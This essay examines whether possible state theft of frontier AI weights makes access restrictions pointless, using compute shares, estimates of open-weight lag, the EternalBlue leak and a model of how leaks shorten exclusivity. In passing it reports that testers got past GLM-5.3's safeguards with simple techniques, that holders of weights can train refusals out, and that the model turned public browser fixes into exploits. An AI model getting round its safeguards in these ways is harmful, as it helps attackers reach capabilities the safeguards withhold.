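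People tend to imply that the prospect of state theft makes access restrictions pointless, rather than state it. David Lindner hints at this argument in his remark that China must already have had Claude Mythos Preview, since an online forum did.

A state could plausibly steal a model's weights, although no such theft is publicly known. It is much less plausible that a theft would make access restrictions pointless, because companies and governments also restrict access to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists and to give defenders time to prepare. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and keeps the copy to itself, criminals still don't have access to it.

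### Keeping a lead over the thief

If the aim of access restrictions is to stay ahead of the state that stole the model, the theft makes them mostly pointless. That state can run the model and train out its refusals, so refusing to sell it an account achieves little. But the state still needs chips, and the stolen model will soon be out of date.

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If each country used its whole share to run the same model, the United States could run about seven copies for every one in China. This is only a rough guide, since companies also use chips for training, and a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A country with the same model but a seventh of the computing power would produce far less research and software with it.

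A shortage of chips matters much less for spying and sabotage, which may need only a few copies of the model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the price Shawn Presser gave in 2023, renting that server costs $16 an hour, so an intelligence agency could afford hundreds of them.

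It is easier to measure how quickly a stolen model falls behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared when closed and open-weight models reached the same score on a general index of ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Anyone who had stolen Fable 5.1 on its launch day would have had about two months before a similarly capable model was free to download. By early December, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was well ahead of both.

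A spy with lasting access to a company's systems could steal each new model for a state, including models the company hasn't released. Restrictions on who may buy access therefore do little to preserve a lead over a state that is good at stealing. That lead would have to come from security or from having more chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, accepts much of this. They call security that could keep out a superpower "implausible". They argue that building it would take years of extreme effort and drive away the people who make American companies successful. They write that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most of those companies, and that many of their colleagues would also have trouble getting cleared for secret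 work.

They would rather deter a rival state by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. On their scale of escalation, stealing weights ranks above spying on a developer's messages and below openly attacking its data centres. They also worry that a company that sealed itself off completely would alarm other states and make an attack more likely.

That last point is debatable, because a rival that steals the weights can use the model as well as learn what it can do. Still, their conclusion about security doesn't depend on it. They want companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who would publish the weights out of conviction, even if the best spies can still get in. This goal makes sense only if the weights are still worth protecting after a superpower has stolen them.

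### What would a state do with stolen weights?

Hendrycks and colleagues think access restrictions are still worthwhile despite the prospect of state theft, because publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it. A superpower has a lot to lose, and other states can deter it. A public release also gives the model to terrorists, who are much more likely to build a biological weapon.

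A state that has stolen a model has reasons not to share it, in addition to the usual reasons for keeping a theft secret. The model is most valuable to the state when few others have it, and publishing it would expose the state's own hospitals, banks and power stations to anyone who used it for hacking.

But some states might publish stolen weights anyway. A government that was behind in AI could decide that it had more to gain from wrecking an American company's business than from keeping a model it lacked the chips to use. It could publish the weights anonymously, as the person who leaked LLaMA did. The weights could also get out by accident, or because a spy, a contractor or a disgruntled official copied them from the government that stole them.

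A state could also give the model to one of its own companies, which could train an open-weight model on the stolen model's answers. The theft would then help criminals even if the stolen file never leaked. This would be very hard to detect, because outsiders would only see a company catching up a little faster than they expected, which happens anyway. There is no public evidence that a state has done this.

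### The hacking tools that the NSA lost

In the closest precedent, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers took hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and began publishing them in August 2016. In April 2017, it published EternalBlue, which breaks into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files.

A month later, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. It locked the files on more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, another program, NotPetya, used the same tool and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. Both governments attributed that attack to the Russian military.

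So a capable intelligence agency had every reason to keep a dangerous tool secret, and the tool still became public. A state that stole a model could lose it in the same way. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, but many people suspected Russian intelligence. If they were right, this is also a case of a state publishing what it had stolen.

In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using some of the NSA's tools since at least March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The group may have copied them from an attack the NSA carried out, and it used them quietly against chosen targets. The public disaster came only after somebody posted the tools publicly, which is strong evidence that there is still something to protect after one rival has a copy.

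The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used its hacking tool EternalBlue for more than five years before losing it. One loss in five years is about 0.2 a year, which probably overstates how often a state would lose stolen weights. EternalBlue is famous because it leaked, and the NSA presumably had many other tools that didn't. To use a hacking tool, an agency also has to send it to its enemies' computers, where they may find it, but it can run a model on its own guarded server. And a hacking tool is a tiny file compared with a frontier model, so it is easier to copy out.

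The case also shows that warning a software maker about a theft can limit the damage. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw in March 2017, a month before the tool became public, reportedly because the NSA had told it about the theft. WannaCry struck that May and mostly hit computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Updates cannot disable a leaked model, but they can close the flaws that attackers would use it to exploit.

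### How long until everyone has it anyway?

Criminals can get a restricted capability through theft, but more commonly they get it when another developer publishes an equally good model. Any restriction can therefore delay them by at most the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and it will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so on this measure it has not shrunk much in two years.

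Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

The lag in hacking seems to be longer. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted those months back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the lag at release must have been about two months shorter.

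In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had "broadly held". In three new tests that simulate attacks on defended networks, Kimi performed about as well as a closed model from June, roughly five months before Kimi's weights came out in November.

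| Source | What it compares | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 93 days; 64 at release |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Attacks on simulated networks | December 2026 | About 5 months at release |

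The gap is roughly three to seven months, with hacking towards the upper end. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who got into a developer's systems could take one of those models and would be further ahead of the public than these figures suggest.

The lag also depends partly on the restrictions, because competitors can train on the answers of any model they can use. If companies kept their best models from the public for longer, open-weight developers would have less to copy and might take longer to catch up.

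### How much exclusivity does a leak destroy?

Suppose that open-weight models catch up with a restricted model after *L* years. Suppose also that copies of the restricted model reach the public at random, at an average rate of *h* a year. The chance that no copy has got out by time *t* is e^(−ht). Adding up that chance over the whole period from launch until *L* gives the average time during which the public does not have the capability:

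(1 − e^(−hL)) / h

The rate *h* includes only leaks to the public. If a state steals the weights and keeps them to itself, *h* doesn't change. If the state might let them leak, the theft raises *h* by the rate at which that would happen.

If a state steals the model on launch day, as the argument assumes, and is as careless with it as the NSA was with EternalBlue, *h* is 0.2. With a lag of six months, the average period of exclusivity then falls from 6 months to 5.7, a loss of about nine days. If five equally careless states each steal a copy, *h* is 1 and the average falls to 4.7 months, which is still more than three-quarters of the time the restriction would have gained without the thefts.

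| Lag | Average exclusivity with no leaks | At 0.2 leaks a year | At 1 leak a year | Chance of a leak before the lag ends, at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 2.9 months | 2.7 months | 22% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months | 39% |
| 1 year | 12 months | 10.9 months | 7.6 months | 63% |
| 3 years | 3 years | 2.3 years | 0.95 years | 95% |

Leaks matter far more when the lag is long. With a three-year lag, going from 0.2 leaks a year to 1 shortens the public's protection by well over a year, compared with one month when the lag is six months. A longer lag gives a leak more time to happen, and each leak brings the capability forward by more. When leaks are rare, the average loss of protection is roughly *hL*²/2, so doubling the lag roughly quadruples the loss.

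Under this formula, the average period of exclusivity can't exceed 1/*h*, however long the lag becomes. That limit is five years at 0.2 leaks a year and one year at 1 leak a year. If one restricted model still leaked each year, even a complete ban on open-weight models would protect the public for less than a year on average. A long period of exclusivity therefore requires very good security as well as tight rules about publication.

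Some of these assumptions are generous. The rate has to cover every model with the same capability, so it rises when a second or third company catches up. The rate also changes over time. LLaMA leaked after about a week, when demand was highest, and an early leak does more damage than a late one. The formula works better for weights that a company keeps to itself than for weights it shares with thousands of people.

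The lag is now only a few months, so restrictions give limited protection against criminals, and theft by a state reduces that protection only slightly. Whether a restriction is worth having depends on what people can do in those months.

### What four months bought

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April 2026, is the best available test. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Z.ai's model as another that can build complete attacks by itself. The restriction therefore gave defenders about four months.

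According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its decision as a success, and finding a flaw does not fix it. But attackers could have found many of the same flaws first if the model had been public from the start.

They also tested the safeguards on GLM-5.3 and got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, competes with the testers, so they have an interest in the result. The strength of a model's safeguards hardly matters against determined criminals who have its weights, though, because they can train it to stop refusing.

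If a state had stolen Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, the state could have spent those months looking for flaws to exploit, and it would probably have found many of the same ones the defenders did. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers using AI. But once a company has fixed a flaw, neither spies nor criminals can use it, so the theft would have made the defenders' work more urgent rather than pointless.

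The Firefox web browser shows both how valuable the defenders' head start was and how easily one can be wasted. Its maker, Mozilla, had early access to Mythos, which found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser. Rescorla, an internet security engineer, generally doubts that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers with similar tools exploit them. But he sets the Mozilla case aside in a footnote because Mozilla had the model before the attackers did. That exception is a good argument for restricted access.

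A few months later, researchers at Epoch AI attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3 in a controlled experiment. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before it updates users' browsers, and anybody who reads a fix can try to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this by itself and broke into six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer and steal saved passwords.

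Before August, few people had a model that could do this, so publishing a fix a little early was less risky. Criminals with $1,000 no longer need a stolen model for this kind of attack, and they can now race to exploit each published fix before users get the update. The obvious response is to shorten the delay between the fix and the update, and the best time to do that was during the months when Mythos was restricted.

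### Are chips like uranium?

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, gave its design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The theft helped end the American monopoly, but it did not make keeping the bomb from other countries pointless, and the two rivals later worked together to do that. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

However, to build a bomb from the design, a country also needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to track. One of the main disagreements about restricting AI is whether it has a similar requirement.

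Hendrycks and colleagues think that the prospect of state theft does make access restrictions pointless, and that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They propose a licence for every sale, inspections to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be, and chips that can report their location and shut down if moved to the wrong country.

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the comparison with nuclear controls. Those controls have needed an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They think the controls were at least somewhat enforceable because nobody could easily do without uranium. But the core techniques of AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rival states to match frontier models within months.

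Toner thinks controlling AI is like controlling nuclear weapons would be if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, because the hardware needed for any given AI capability keeps getting cheaper. At first, inspectors would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

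Her version fits the evidence best. The $16 server shows that chips are a much smaller obstacle to running a finished model than to training one. Chip controls can therefore slow down a rival state or limit how widely it uses a stolen model, but they can't stop a well-funded criminal gang from running a leaked one. They will become even less effective as smaller models improve.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure former Soviet nuclear material, because neither side wanted terrorists to get it. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to argue that the United States should urge China to guard its chips. By the same reasoning, if China stole a dangerous American model, the United States would have an interest in China keeping the weights secure.

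### How much should anyone pay for the time?

Nobody discussed here thinks that restrictions can last for ever. Toner criticises Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to make society more resilient. Their proposals do look permanent, since a government would not set up a system to track every advanced chip for only a few months, but their stated aim is close to Toner's.

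The more serious disagreement is about the harm that restrictions could do. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists leaked weights among the shocks that restriction handles badly. A government that relies on keeping a model away from dangerous people may neglect the defences it needs if they get it. The essay also argues that restriction would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of products. It compares this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. WannaCry later spread through Windows in the same way, using a stolen tool.

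In a later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions tend to grow. A government that wants a few months' delay can ask companies to test their models before release, which Kapoor and Narayanan regard as a fairly mild measure that could help defenders. A government that wants years would have to restrict open-weight models, and then even paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They expect the damage to be greater "when the dam eventually breaks" if restriction is the main defence and nobody has invested in resilience.

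The exclusivity calculation shows why neglecting other defences would be dangerous. With a three-year lag and one leak a year, a leak before the lag ends is almost certain, and it would bring the capability forward by about two years on average. A country that had planned on three years would be badly unprepared. That is a good reason not to rely on a restriction, but the restriction would still have given the public nearly a year of protection, twice as much as with a six-month lag.

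Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the question of where to stop. They want an international agreement not to publish models that are as good as expert virologists, because such models could help people make biological weapons. They would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause a catastrophe, rather than require companies to have a licence to develop AI. The limit on publishing virologist-level models is clear, but it will become harder to maintain as the cost of training them falls.

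Biology is also where a longer delay would be most useful. A software company can fix a known flaw in days. For biology, Toner's suggestions include broad vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks, all of which take years. A lag of a few months might be enough to repair much of the world's most important software, but not to put these measures in place.

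Rescorla makes a stronger case against restriction than the argument from state theft, and his case doesn't depend on theft. He argues that good open-weight models already exist and that people with criminal aims can get them whatever the law says, especially if only some countries restrict them. He concludes that governments should concentrate on what attackers do once they have a model. Governments can help hospitals and power companies secure their software, and control the materials used to make chemical and biological weapons.

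This argument is convincing for models that are already out, but it applies much less to the next capability, which no open-weight model has yet. People could have made the same argument in April 2026 about the open-weight models available then, and defenders with Mythos would still have had four useful months.

Rescorla also disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about who benefits when everybody has these tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs for finding software flaws have been far better than unaided people for years. Anyone could download these programs, and they mainly helped defenders. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time. If he is right, each month of delay is worth more than his own recommendations imply. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this possibility. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk,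 and accept that restricting the most advanced models might help in the short run.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, who want resilience to be the main approach, acknowledged that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Toner supports short delays for the same reason, but she warns that her approach may fail if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive at once. It could also fail if somebody finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking.

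She suggests a second way to gain time, which doesn't depend on keeping the weights secure. If companies and governments can forecast a dangerous capability, they can start preparing before any model has it. Testing how much a model helps novices with biology is one way to forecast. In 2025, she thought such tests had already given governments enough warning about known diseases to begin preparing. A spy who steals the weights can shorten the time between a capability's appearance and its spread, but can't undo preparations made before it appeared.

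Governments have been slow to make those preparations. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions are tempting because a president can impose them on a few companies with one order, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. One of the few recent federal efforts they could cite was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on the risk of AI-assisted hacking.
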